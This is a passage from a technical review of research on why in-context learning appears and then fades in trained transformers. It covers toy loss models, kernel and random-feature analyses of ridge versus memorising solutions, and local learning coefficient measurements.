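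This is good evidence that learning CIWL can produce parts that ICL needs. It is less clear that CIWL supplies them first in ordinary training, where ICL was already visible after about 3 million sequences, far fewer than it took for the borrowed weights to become useful. The counts are not strictly comparable because the two kinds of data differ. The simplest reading is that both strategies improve the shared layer together from early in training.

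ICL does not help CIWL in the same way. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed at nearly its usual pace. ICL is close to the path towards CIWL but isn't a necessary stage.

ICL still appeared temporarily when training on ordinary data started from early checkpoints of the CIWL-only network, but not when it started from later ones. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which a memorising circuit that finishes first leaves no error for ICL to remove.

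Singh and colleagues also tested the guess about lucky starting weights. They identified the three first-layer heads that ICL relied on, then retrained the model from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout. ICL appeared slightly later and faded somewhat more slowly. Other heads took over their role, so the effect doesn't depend on a circuit that happened to be nearly complete at the start.

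### A toy loss with two mechanisms

Singh and colleagues condensed these findings into a small model. It has four vectors, a, b, c and d, with targets a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to lower the loss

(A + μ₁) × D + α‖a ⊗ d‖²,

where

A = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² and D = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖².

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared results. A product of three vectors is correct only if all three vectors are correct, just as a circuit works only if all its parts work.

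A is the error of ICL and D is the error of CIWL. The vectors b and c appear in both and stand for the shared second layer. The vectors a and d stand for the two uses of the first layer. The last term, with strength α, penalises having both at once. Because A and D are multiplied together, removing either error removes most of the loss. The offset μ₁ makes the outcome unequal, since some loss remains if the network eliminates A but not D.

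In the main simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each, d has 160, and α and μ₁ are both 0.1. If we scale the target products, and the penalty at a = a\* and d = d\*, to size 1, and suppose that b and c are already right, the loss at four landmarks is:

| State | (A + μ₁) × D | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism (a = 0, d = 0) | 1.1 × 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 × 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
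| Both | 0.1 × 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 1.1 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training then runs as follows.

1. All the vectors start at random values, and the loss hardly moves until several of them have begun to line up with their targets.
2. The short vector a learns faster than the long vector d. Together with b and c it nearly eliminates A, and ICL appears.
3. The factor multiplying D has now fallen from 1.1 to about 0.1, so d learns far more slowly. It still learns, because μ₁ keeps the factor above zero.
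4. As d improves, D shrinks, and with it the gradient that holds a in place. The penalty pushes a towards zero and A rises again. A larger A speeds up d, which weakens a further.
5. Training ends with a at zero and d at its target.

No loss barrier separates ICL from what follows it. Suppose a, b and c equal their targets and d has reached a fraction y of its target. The loss is then 0.1(1 − y)² + 0.1y², which falls from 0.1 at y = 0 to 0.05 at y = 1/2. Gradient descent can therefore leave the ICL state by small downhill steps, which the Bayesian theory in the earlier section could not guarantee.

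The curves kept this shape across 12 random starts, apart from a few runs that never left the initial plateau. Unexpectedly, CIWL briefly got worse just as ICL was nearly complete, then improved again. Singh and colleagues had not built this effect into the model on purpose, but when they went back to the transformer, they found a similar effect in its loss on the CIWL test. They don't fully understand it.

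### When the match is exact

Setting μ₁ to zero gives ICL and CIWL the same final loss. In the simulations, ICL then appeared first and stayed, because nothing drove d once A was gone. This suggested that a real network would keep ICL if the data removed its disadvantage.

Singh and colleagues looked for that disadvantage in the matching step. ICL requires recognising that two different drawings show the same character, and the drawing in the context varies between sequences. CIWL always compares the query with a fixed label. The researchers therefore made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so the stored associations were no easier to learn.

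ICL now persisted, and the score on the Flip test settled at 1. The same change worked in the 12-layer 2023 network with MLPs, where three drawings in the context match the query. Its ordinary run had only partly lost ICL by the end, but the run with identical drawings showed no sign of a decline.

This result also helps explain the disagreement about penalties. Nguyen and Reddy always used an exact copy of the query, and their networks lost ICL only when an uneven penalty put ICL at a disadvantage. In the artificial data of Chan and colleagues where ICL lasted, the inputs also had no noise, so the example in the context again matched the query exactly. The result supports the 2023 conjecture that an imperfect match leaves ICL with a little extra loss.

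However, identical drawings may change more than the final loss. They probably also make ICL faster to learn, and learning speed and final preference are separate quantities in the toy model. Singh and colleagues did not measure the final loss of each strategy on its own, which would have shown whether the change brought μ₁ to zero.

### Which parts researchers measured and which they assumed

The race account is strongest when researchers measure a speed in one experiment and use it to predict another, as Nguyen and Reddy did with the exponent 0.7. In their toy loss, however, Singh and colleagues chose 160 entries for d to make CIWL slow. That is reasonable, because CIWL has to store 12,800 associations, but the model doesn't derive 160 from 12,800. The model can't predict how many training sequences pass before ICL peaks, or how that number changes with the number of classes.

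The final preference for one strategy also has a different source in each version of the account. Nguyen and Reddy attribute it to an uneven penalty, Chan and colleagues attribute it to the limits of attention or to queries without a match, and in the toy loss it comes from the constant μ₁. The experiment with identical drawings makes imperfect matching the best-supported source in the character task, but it gives no general rule for predicting which of two strategies will last.

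The claim that the fastest strategy forms first also needs qualifying, because a strategy's speed can depend on what else the data allows the network to learn. The network learned ICL slowly when the data allowed only ICL, but quickly when the data also allowed CIWL. To predict which strategy will form first, researchers would need to know which parts the strategies share and how quickly training builds those parts. So far they have found this out by analyzing the components of trained networks.

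The shared layer may also be specific to this design. The two-layer network acquired ICL only with learned position embeddings, which are adjustable vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. It never acquired ICL with two other common schemes, although larger networks can do so without learned embeddings. When the researchers added MLPs and used 5 drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and then came back. They chose the network without MLPs partly because it is hard to tell which strategy is final when ICL can return.

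Competition between circuits seems more general than the sharing of parts, since it appears in networks of different depths and on different tasks. But transience may not require competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon found the same rise and fall in kernel machines, which combine fixed features and can't form circuits.

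## The view that the early solution is an unfinished version of the late one

A network can gain an ability and then lose it even if nothing it has learned ever weakens. Suppose that its output has two components, one that grows quickly and one that grows slowly:

a₁ = 1 − exp(−t) and a₂ = 1 − exp(−t/20),

where t is training time. On a training task, the output is a₁ + 0.5a₂ and the target is 1.5. On a new task, the output is a₁ − 0.5a₂ and the target is 1. The slow component improves the answer to the training task but pushes the answer to the new task the wrong way.

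| Time (t) | a₁ | a₂ | Squared error on the training task | Squared error on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The error on the training task falls throughout training. The error on the new task falls to 0.012 at about t = 4 and then climbs to 0.25. The fast component, which is the only part that reduces the error on the new task, is still at full strength at the end, so the good performance on that task disappears without any structure dissolving.

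Turnbull and Simon argue that, for in-context linear regression, ridge is an incomplete version of dMMSE, and that a network therefore generalises only while it still underfits the memorising solution. Their main evidence comes from kernel machines and related models.

### False generalisations in deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the same arithmetic earlier to model how children learn about categories in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their model is a deep linear network that predicts the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. They split the correlations between items and properties into modes, each of which links a pattern of items to a pattern of properties. One mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates the canary from the salmon.

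The network learns strong modes first. The time to learn a mode of strength s is about (τ/s) log(s/ε), where τ is a constant and ε is the mode's small starting size. With ε = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 takes 3.8τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 6.9τ.

The prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from these modes. The animal–plant mode raises it, because one of the two animals flies, and the bird–fish mode later lowers it. So for a while the network predicts that salmon can fly, although no training example supports this. The total error still falls throughout, because the animal–plant mode improves many other predictions. The error on this training item rises and then falls, as success on new tasks does in the regression task, and both patterns come from adding components that grow at different speeds.

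Saxe and colleagues also proved that a shallow linear network, which has a single weight matrix, never makes such temporary errors if its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under those conditions, all modes grow in step, as 1 − exp(−t/τ), so no prediction can overshoot. The proof need not rule out transience in the models that Turnbull and Simon use, which also train only one layer. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that correlations between inputs affect how fast a shallow network learns. A shallow model can therefore show transience if its features differ enough in variance.

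### Spectral bias

A kernel is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. A kernel machine predicts by taking a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, and training determines only the weights. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, possibly infinite list of features.

For a given distribution of inputs, every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions φᵢ, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. We can write the function that the machine should learn as a sum of these eigenfunctions with different coefficients. After n training examples, the machine's average prediction contains a fraction

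λᵢ / (λᵢ + ζ)

of component i, where ζ is a number that falls as n grows. When ζ is 0.01, a component with eigenvalue 1 is 99% complete and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 is only 1% complete. The fractions add up to at most n, so each example can complete at most one component.

Spectral bias is the tendency to learn components with large eigenvalues first. Under gradient descent on fixed features, a component with eigenvalue λ grows as 1 − exp(−λt) in suitable units of time, so the two components at the start of this section have eigenvalues of 1 and 1/20. For neural networks in general, the term usually means learning slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

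A component can have a large eigenvalue without being useful. In the regression task with L examples of d numbers each, about L²d²/2 quadratic functions of the input contribute nothing to the right answer but have larger eigenvalues than the term that produces generalisation. Turnbull and Simon therefore estimate that a kernel machine needs about L²d²/2 training sequences before it generalises, or about 600 for L = 7 and d = 5.

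### The three phases of learning

The eigenfunctions have no exact formula in this task, so Turnbull and Simon derive an approximation and check it numerically for four kernels. The eigenfunctions are roughly polynomials in the numbers that make up the input sequence, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. As the number of training sequences grows, the machine goes through three phases:

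1. It learns the degree-one term and applies the average training task to every query.
2. It learns a degree-three term based on Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the example inputs, each multiplied by its target. The degree is three because the prediction multiplies a target, an input and the query.
3. It learns terms of degree five and higher, which contain products of several such sums. They pull the estimate towards the nearest training task, which is memorisation.

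If the average training task is zero and each number in an input has variance 1/d, the estimated task at the end of the second phase is

ŵ ≈ (d / (L + d + 1)) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

This formula doesn't include any of the training tasks, so it works equally well for new tasks. It also resembles ridge regression, which multiplies the same sum, Σ yᵢxᵢ = Xᵀy, by the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. In a long sequence, XᵀX is close to (L/d)I, so multiplying by this inverse is close to multiplying by a constant.

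Since Σ yᵢxᵢ is (L/d)w on average, the estimate recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task w. This fraction is 96/100, or 0.96, with 96 examples in three dimensions, and 16/25, or 0.64, with 16 examples in eight dimensions. Noise lowers both figures slightly. Adding a degree-five term that also generalises would raise the second figure by about 0.21. The degree-three term is a good substitute for ridge only when the sequence is long compared with the number of dimensions.

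Turnbull and Simon also derive an exact relation between the two solutions that doesn't depend on sequence length. It uses cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third and fourth measure skewness and excess kurtosis. In a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. If we replace the M training tasks in the dMMSE formula with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, we get ridge, adjusted to that mean and covariance. Ridge therefore uses only the first two cumulants of the training tasks, while dMMSE uses all of them.

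The earlier example with slopes 1 and −0.5 illustrates this. Given one example with x = 1 and y = 0.8, dMMSE predicted 1.0 and ridge predicted 0.71. The two slopes have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.5625. A normal distribution with these values, and the same noise variance of 0.125, gives

(0.8 + 0.222 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.222) = 0.70,

where 0.222 is 0.125/0.5625. Discarding everything but the mean and variance of the slopes moves the answer from 1.0 almost exactly to that of ridge.

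According to Turnbull and Simon, the number of tasks, M, matters mainly because it affects how closely the set of training tasks resembles a normal distribution. The tasks are drawn at random from a normal distribution, so their higher cumulants come only from sampling error and shrink roughly as 1/√M. Quadrupling M roughly halves them, which leaves the network less to memorise.

### Transience in models with fixed features

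Some earlier evidence suggested that in-context learning doesn't depend on attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that plain multi-layer perceptrons learn in context about as well as transformers with the same amount of compute. Unlike kernel machines, these networks can learn features.

In their kernel experiments, Turnbull and Simon used 16 tasks in five dimensions and 7 examples per sequence. They could handle at most about 50,000 training sequences, and the measured errors agreed with the theory up to that point. The predicted rise in error on new tasks continues far beyond it, and the theoretical curves run to 10¹² sequences.

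To reach memorisation in an actual run, they trained a random-feature network, which has two layers, the first fixed at its random starting weights. The network had 8,192 features and was trained on 8 tasks in four dimensions, with 5 examples per sequence. Training lasted 3.3 million steps, each with 1,024 new sequences.

Error on new tasks fell below that of dMMSE after 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences, as the degree-three term formed, and was lowest when that term levelled off. The error rose again after about 10⁷ sequences, as a degree-five term formed. This is strong evidence that transience doesn't require circuits, because the network could not form any and Turnbull and Simon measured the two terms separately from the error.

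Another experiment used only 4 tasks in three dimensions. Turnbull and Simon chose them to have zero mean and identity covariance, like the distribution of new tasks. Four such tasks lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for example (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). With 96 examples per sequence, a random-feature network began to generalise after about a million sequences and soon did so almost perfectly. It had shown no sign of memorising when the run ended at roughly 800 million sequences, although the theory predicts that it eventually would.

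In three dimensions, at least four tasks are needed, because with fewer there would be some direction in which the tasks don't vary. This may be why Carroll and colleagues saw almost no generalisation from four or fewer tasks in eight dimensions.

Accounts based on a preference for simple solutions do little to explain why ridge came first, because storing four tasks takes only 12 numbers. They could more easily explain why generalisation lasted. With noise variance 0.05 and 96 examples, ridge's error on the training tasks is only about 0.05 × 3/96 = 0.0016 higher than dMMSE's, so memorising would barely reduce the error. The experiment was a single run of a random-feature network. A transformer trained on the same four tasks would be a fairer test of accounts designed for transformers.

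Turnbull and Simon also varied M from 1 to 1,024, using eight-dimensional tasks. As M grew, error on new tasks moved from dMMSE's towards ridge's, as in transformers, but didn't reach it. However, they ended each run once the network was close to the best possible degree-three solution. These results therefore show how well networks with different M generalise at that stage, and can't explain why transformers above the task diversity threshold stay with ridge after long training.

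### Removing the fourth cumulant

Results from fixed-feature models would matter less if transformers memorised in some unrelated way. Turnbull and Simon tested for this possibility with the 12-layer transformers mentioned earlier, trained on 256 tasks in eight dimensions with 16 examples per sequence. The theory predicts that changing the higher cumulants will change when memorisation begins, even with the same number of tasks.

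They gave every set of tasks a mean of exactly zero and a covariance equal to the identity matrix. One set was otherwise random. For the other two, they took 128 vectors together with their negatives, which removes skewness and all other odd cumulants. They then adjusted the vectors numerically until the fourth cumulant was 0.3 times its starting value in one set and almost zero in the other. According to the theory, once the odd cumulants are gone, the fourth cumulant is the first one a network can use to memorise.

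A smaller fourth cumulant delayed memorisation, and removing it prevented memorisation throughout the 300,000-step run. The error of dMMSE on new tasks differed too little between the sets to explain the different starting times.

This is the best evidence that the theory applies to transformers, because it correctly predicted the effect of a change that didn't alter the number of tasks. The random set also differs from the other two in skewness, so comparing the two symmetric sets is a better test of the fourth cumulant's effect, although the adjustment also pushed the sixth cumulant towards zero. The transformer that kept generalising might still memorise eventually, because its tasks still have higher cumulants.

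The transformers also can't have followed the polynomial account literally. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the degree-three term recovers only 64% of the task, while transformers in this kind of experiment nearly match ridge. They apparently learn to make full use of the tasks' mean and covariance before they use the higher cumulants, whatever the degree of the polynomials involved. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features acquire the extra degree-five generalising term early, which would account for part of the difference.

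### Similar patterns in image models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, present the same puzzle. The solution with the lowest training loss can only reproduce training images, yet trained models produce new ones. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small pictures of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training pictures, n. The models began copying training pictures after about 300n steps, so with 1,024 pictures, the model produces good images without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

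Copying was still delayed in proportion to n when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on all the pictures at every step, so the delay can't be explained by each picture being used less often in a larger training set. They attribute it to spectral bias. The function that the model learns has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and an irregular part, which depends on the particular training pictures and takes longer to learn. In a random-feature version of the model, they could calculate both learning times from the eigenvalues. Their account is close to Turnbull and Simon's, but it also predicts how the time to memorise grows with the amount of data. Turnbull and Simon don't offer a similar formula for the number of tasks.

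Image classifiers lose an ability in a related way. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on artificial ones that matched only the means and covariances of each class. The classifiers did well on the artificial images early in training and worse later. The researchers also edited images of one class to give them the pixel-value distribution of another. Between about steps 16 and 4,096, the classifiers tended to assign the edited images to the class whose distribution they had been given, and this tendency was strongest at about step 512.

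These classifiers first used simple statistics and later also became sensitive to more complex ones, which the artificial images lacked. As in the regression task, the early ability can disappear because of what the network learns in addition to it. It isn't certain that simplicity determines the order in which networks learn patterns. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple.

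### Where this view parts from the other three

Carroll and colleagues treat ridge and dMMSE as separate solutions and propose that training favours first ridge and then dMMSE. In a random-feature network, the loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights, so it has no separate minimum for ridge and no barrier to cross. The network passes close to ridge as the loss falls, and this doesn't require the balance between loss and complexity to shift. Turnbull and Simon agree that the simpler solution comes first, but they explain the order by speed of learning and measure simplicity by the degree of a polynomial or the order of a cumulant.

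Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as a weighted average of ridge and dMMSE. The example at the start of this section shows why that description could fit even if nothing inside the network weighs two strategies. Once a₁ has reached 1, the output on the training task is

1 + 0.5a₂ = (1 − a₂) × 1 + a₂ × 1.5,

which is an average of a generalising answer of 1 and a memorising answer of 1.5, with weight a₂ on the latter. The same weight gives the right output on the new task. An average of two strategies would look different from one unfinished solution if the higher-degree terms formed one after another. A network that had learned the degree-five terms but not those of degree seven would make predictions that no average of ridge and dMMSE could reproduce.

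This view differs from the race account on the role of competition. In the models of Nguyen and Reddy and of Singh and colleagues, a circuit that reduces the error slows the learning of its rival. The components of a kernel machine don't slow each other's learning in this way, because each accounts for a separate part of the error. Transience can therefore occur without competition, but this doesn't show that it does so in transformers, which depends on their internal mechanisms.

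Memorisation speed is the weakest point in extending the theory from kernel machines to transformers. In the experiments with up to 1,024 tasks in eight dimensions, Turnbull and Simon estimate that the random-feature networks would have needed at least 100 times as many sequences before degree-five terms began to form. A transformer on nearly the same task memorised 256 tasks within 300,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 19 million sequences. Learning features evidently makes memorisation much faster, and a theory of fixed features can't predict by how much.

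The theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect the generalising solution to be part of the memorising one in other tasks too, but they don't try to prove it. This is plausible in regression because both predictors use the same two summaries of the examples, XᵀX and Xᵀy. It is harder to argue for the character task, because pure in-weights learning doesn't use the examples there, so in-context learning is not obviously an unfinished version of it. The hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found uses the labels in the context, but nobody has shown that in-context learning is a truncated version of that strategy.

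## Whether the structure that vanishes is simpler than its successor

The tradeoff account works only if the early structure is simpler than the one that replaces it. Ridge has a higher loss on the training tasks than dMMSE, so any preference for ridge has to come from lower complexity. The rational account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* has the same requirement. In the race account, the early structure only has to be faster to learn and could be more complex than its successor.

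The evidence comes from several measures of complexity, none of which researchers have applied in both of the main tasks in the same way:

| Measure | Task | Simpler solution |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | Characters | The early one, by inference |
| Layers needed | Characters | The late one |
| Associations to store | Characters | The early one |
| Program length | Regression | The early one, increasingly so as M grows |
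| Polynomial degree | Regression | The early one |
| LLC at the end of training | Regression | The early one, once M is large enough for transience |
| LLC during training | Regression | The early one for some M, unclear for others |

The early solution is simpler in storage, program length and polynomial degree almost by definition. A memorising solution has to store something for every task or character, and Turnbull and Simon obtain the generalising solution by truncating the memorising one at its Gaussian statistics. The other measures are more informative because either solution could have turned out simpler.

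### The size of the weights

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of weight size by applying weight decay to the whole network in the character task, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. As they increased the constant, in-context learning (ICL) declined more gently, until it no longer declined during training. In-weights learning (IWL) became the transient strategy instead, although its accuracy was low throughout. When the constant was above 0.0001, ICL faded again, and IWL accuracy never rose above zero.

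Singh and colleagues inferred that the in-context learning (ICL) circuit has smaller weights than the in-weights learning (IWL) circuit. To see why, suppose that the squared weights add up to 500 for ICL and 600 for IWL, and that IWL's loss is lower by 0.001 before any weight penalty is added. If the penalty is 0.00001 times the sum of squared weights, it is 0.001 higher for IWL, so the two solutions are equally good. A stronger penalty favours ICL, and a weaker one favours IWL.

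Under a very strong penalty, every solution has a higher total loss than guessing. With the same invented numbers and a constant of 0.02, the penalty on ICL alone would be 10, while guessing among 1,600 labels gives a loss of only 7.4. This could explain why ICL doesn't last under strong weight decay, but not why it forms. It is also uncertain whether another strategy replaced ICL. The IWL test contains neither a matching drawing nor the right label, so a network that had switched to the hybrid strategy, CIWL, would also have scored close to zero.

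The inference about weight size is reasonable but indirect, because weight decay also affects how fast each circuit develops. ICL might persist because weight decay holds back memorising, whatever the final sizes of the two circuits. Weight size also depends on how a network divides up a calculation. Multiplying by 1 and then by 1 has the same effect as multiplying by 4 and then by 0.25, but the squared weights add up to 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second.

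These results also can't replace a measurement of the LLC. A penalty of fixed strength is part of the loss, so it belongs to the free energy term that grows in proportion to n. It can make ICL the better solution permanently, whereas a lower LLC could only delay the switch.

### Layers and stored associations

Measured by depth, ICL is more complex than the CIWL that replaces it, which is the reverse of what the tradeoff account needs. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer attention-only transformer on their ordinary data. It learned CIWL about as well as the two-layer network did, but it never learned ICL. One layer is enough for CIWL because a head can attend directly from the query to its label and copy it, whereas an induction circuit normally needs two layers.

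However, the two-layer network did not use the one-layer version of CIWL. Its second layer relied on the first for both its keys and the information it copied. Without the first layer's effect on the copied information, accuracy on the CIWL test fell to 59.3%. The number of attention layers ICL needs also depends on the input format, since one was enough in experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues.

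*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps separate depth from the number of weights. It compares an ordinary transformer with a grown model, which starts shallow and gains layers during training, and with looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. In-context learning was again transient in the character task, but the grown and looped models relied more on the context than the ordinary model of the same effective depth.

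Looped models were sometimes worse at IWL. They have fewer distinct weights for the same number of processing steps, so this result would make sense if matching mainly requires steps and memorising mainly requires weights. ICL would then be simpler than IWL in the weights it needs but more complex in the steps. This explanation fits the grown model less well, because that model favoured the context without a similar loss of IWL.

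CIWL requires more storage than ICL. It needs an association for each of the 12,800 characters in the 2025 experiments, while ICL copies whatever label is present. An exact record of which label belongs to which character would take about 156,000 bits if the labels were assigned at random. CIWL can work with less because it only has to choose between the two labels in the context. Suppose every label has a random six-bit code and the network stores the right code for each character. The wrong label then has the same code as the right one 1 time in 64, and guessing in those cases gives an error rate of 0.8%, close to the network's 1.3%. This rough version still takes about 77,000 bits.

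The network has to fit these associations into eight second-layer heads with eight dimensions each. Singh and colleagues found what they consider preliminary evidence that the heads work together. The heads' attention looked alike on average but differed on individual sequences. When only one of these heads was active, sharpening its attention improved the network's answers, but when all eight were active, the same change often made the answers worse.

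A larger store probably also takes longer to fill, so the difference in storage fits both accounts equally well. The toy loss has the same ambiguity, because the 160 entries of the vector d make CIWL both larger and slower than ICL.

Experiments that change the speed of learning without changing the circuit's size are more useful. When Nguyen and Reddy balanced the labels in each context, the matching circuit still needed the same parts, but many more networks failed to learn it, as their race model predicted. Under the tradeoff account, this result would have to come from a change in the local learning coefficient or the loss gap, and nobody has measured whether either changed enough.

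### The LLC while a network trains

The end-of-training estimates for regression compare fully trained networks. To see what happens as networks shift from ridge to dMMSE, Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run.

For some of the smaller values of M at which transience occurs, the complexity estimate spiked around the turning point, when error on new tasks was lowest. Carroll and colleagues interpret the spike as a transition from an early, simple form of ridge to an early, more complex form of dMMSE. If they are right, the spike is the most direct evidence for the tradeoff account, because complexity rises as dMMSE replaces ridge.

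For larger M in the transient range, the spike was weaker or absent. The LLC estimates were still higher than those of the network trained on unlimited tasks, both during training and at the end, but the curves showed no clear sign of a switch. In all the runs, the LLC fell towards the end of training. At these larger M, the turning point came shortly before or during this fall, so the fall may have hidden a rise.

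A smaller regression transformer, with about 50,000 weights, may help explain the late fall. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on sequences that each contained a new task. During the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict roughly zero whatever the examples were. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. The estimated LLC rose over both periods, then fell from step 40,000 to 320,000. During that fall, predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

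During the fall, many weights in the network's normalisation layers went to zero. These layers rescale the vector at each position and multiply each of its 64 entries by an adjustable weight. If that weight is zero, the entry no longer reaches the next layer. The collapse was strongest just before the output, and the network's prediction ended up depending on only a handful of the 64 entries.

A collapse like this can lower the LLC without changing the network's predictions. A weight that reads from a missing entry has no effect on the loss, so it no longer adds the 1/2 that it would at a regular minimum. If the missing entry fed 64 such weights, the LLC would fall by 32. The argument is exact only when the normalisation weight and any constant added after it are exactly zero. Hoogland and colleagues don't know how much of the measured fall it explains. The collapse happened without weight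 decay, so some other feature of training must favour it.

This network had no fixed set of tasks to memorise, so the LLC can fall late in training without a switch between ridge and dMMSE. The fall also means that ridge has no single LLC even within one run, which adds to the doubt about using a fully trained ridge network to represent one that only passes near ridge early in training.

Transformers trained to sort lists of numbers also become simpler after they have learned the task. In a version with two attention heads, the LLC starts to fall at around step 1,000, as the heads specialise in different ranges of numbers. Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because the LLC also falls in a version with one head, though less.

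The local learning coefficient (LLC) can fall while a new mechanism is forming. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when the previous-token heads of the induction circuit were developing. A rise or fall in the LLC doesn't identify the structure responsible, so researchers also have to examine the network's behaviour and components.

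The collapse might also help explain why networks above the task diversity threshold stay with ridge. Carroll and colleagues found that the turning point begins to overlap with the general fall in the LLC at roughly the threshold. They suggest that once many weights have collapsed, it may be hard for the network to develop a new solution. Whether ridge persists would then depend partly on timing, as well as on how loss and complexity compare. They call the evidence for this idea preliminary.

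### Estimates away from a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not minima. An example with one weight shows how estimating it elsewhere can go wrong. The loss θ² has its minimum at θ = 0, where the LLC is 1/2. Suppose training has only reached θ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25, and a researcher estimates the LLC there with nβ = 30.

- With almost no pull towards the starting point, the sampler drifts to the true minimum and finds an average loss of 0.017. The estimate is 30 × (0.017 − 0.25), or about −7.
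- With a very strong pull (γ = 6,000), the sampler stays near 0.5 and the estimate is −0.14. At the true minimum, the same pull would give an estimate of 0.005 instead of 1/2.

A strong pull makes the estimate more stable but can also distort it. Comparing checkpoints is safer than relying on individual values, provided the settings stay the same, but the distortion may still vary as the shape of the loss changes.

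In practice, the method has given sensible results, including in the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues and the toy network of Chen and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues also obtained stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, and five runs of their regression transformer from different random starts went through the same stages. They still regard the theoretical justification as an open problem. They suggest that the estimate may describe some function other than the training loss, for which the current weights are at a balance point.

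*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives a more precise defence of LLC estimates for models that predict sequences. It breaks the patterns in the data into components, called modes, and argues that the estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain strength. An estimate therefore describes how well the weights fit a simplified version of the data. The weights may be at a minimum for this simplified data even if they are not at one for the real data.

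If the same holds for regression, an estimate near the turning point might measure the complexity of ridge as a solution to simplified data, in which the details of individual tasks are too faint to matter. The estimate would then be meaningful, but estimates before and after the switch could refer to different simplified data. A rise would therefore not necessarily mean that one solution is more complex than the other on the actual training tasks.

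The problem may be unavoidable for some transient structures. In the toy loss of Singh and colleagues, for example, a downhill path leads out of the ICL state, so that state is not a minimum and, strictly speaking, has no LLC.

Curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises around the current weights, is a more familiar measure than the LLC, but it can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, curvature began to fall at about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 curvature rose while the LLC fell. Standard measures of curvature mostly reflect the steepest directions and can't distinguish a completely flat direction from one in which the loss rises as θ⁴. This is a good reason to prefer the LLC here, but it also makes it hard to check one measure against the other.

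### Measurements that would settle the point

A direct test in regression would be to estimate the LLC of ridge and dMMSE in the same architecture, using data from the same M tasks. At high M, where ordinary training never reaches dMMSE, researchers could train a network to imitate dMMSE's predictions, then continue training it on the ordinary data until it settles. They could do the same for ridge, but at low M the network might move away from ridge before they could measure its LLC.

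The character task offers a better opportunity to compare ICL with CIWL. ICL persists when the drawing in the context is identical to the query, so it probably lies at or near a minimum for those data. A network that has already learned CIWL might also keep using it on those data, as happens in the toy loss when the two strategies have the same final loss. If so, researchers could compare the two with the same architecture, data and sampling settings.

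As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published LLC estimates for both regression solutions at the same M, or for ICL and CIWL in the character task. If ICL had the higher LLC and still appeared first, the tradeoff account could not explain the order, at least with the LLC as its measure. A lower LLC for ICL would fit both accounts, since the simpler strategy might come first only because it is faster to learn. Separating the two accounts would require a task in which the simpler of two solutions is slower to learn.

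## Whether there are two circuits, and whether the first must give way

If the early solution is an unfinished version of the late one, its parts should stay in place as training continues, whereas some of them should stop working if another circuit replaces it. The regression studies described so far mostly compare outputs, so they can't determine which happens. Transformers trained on a finite set of Markov chains provide better evidence because researchers have traced their circuits. These transformers also help answer whether the early solution always gives way in the end.

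### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Markov-chain task from the first section. Each of the M training chains has ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities.

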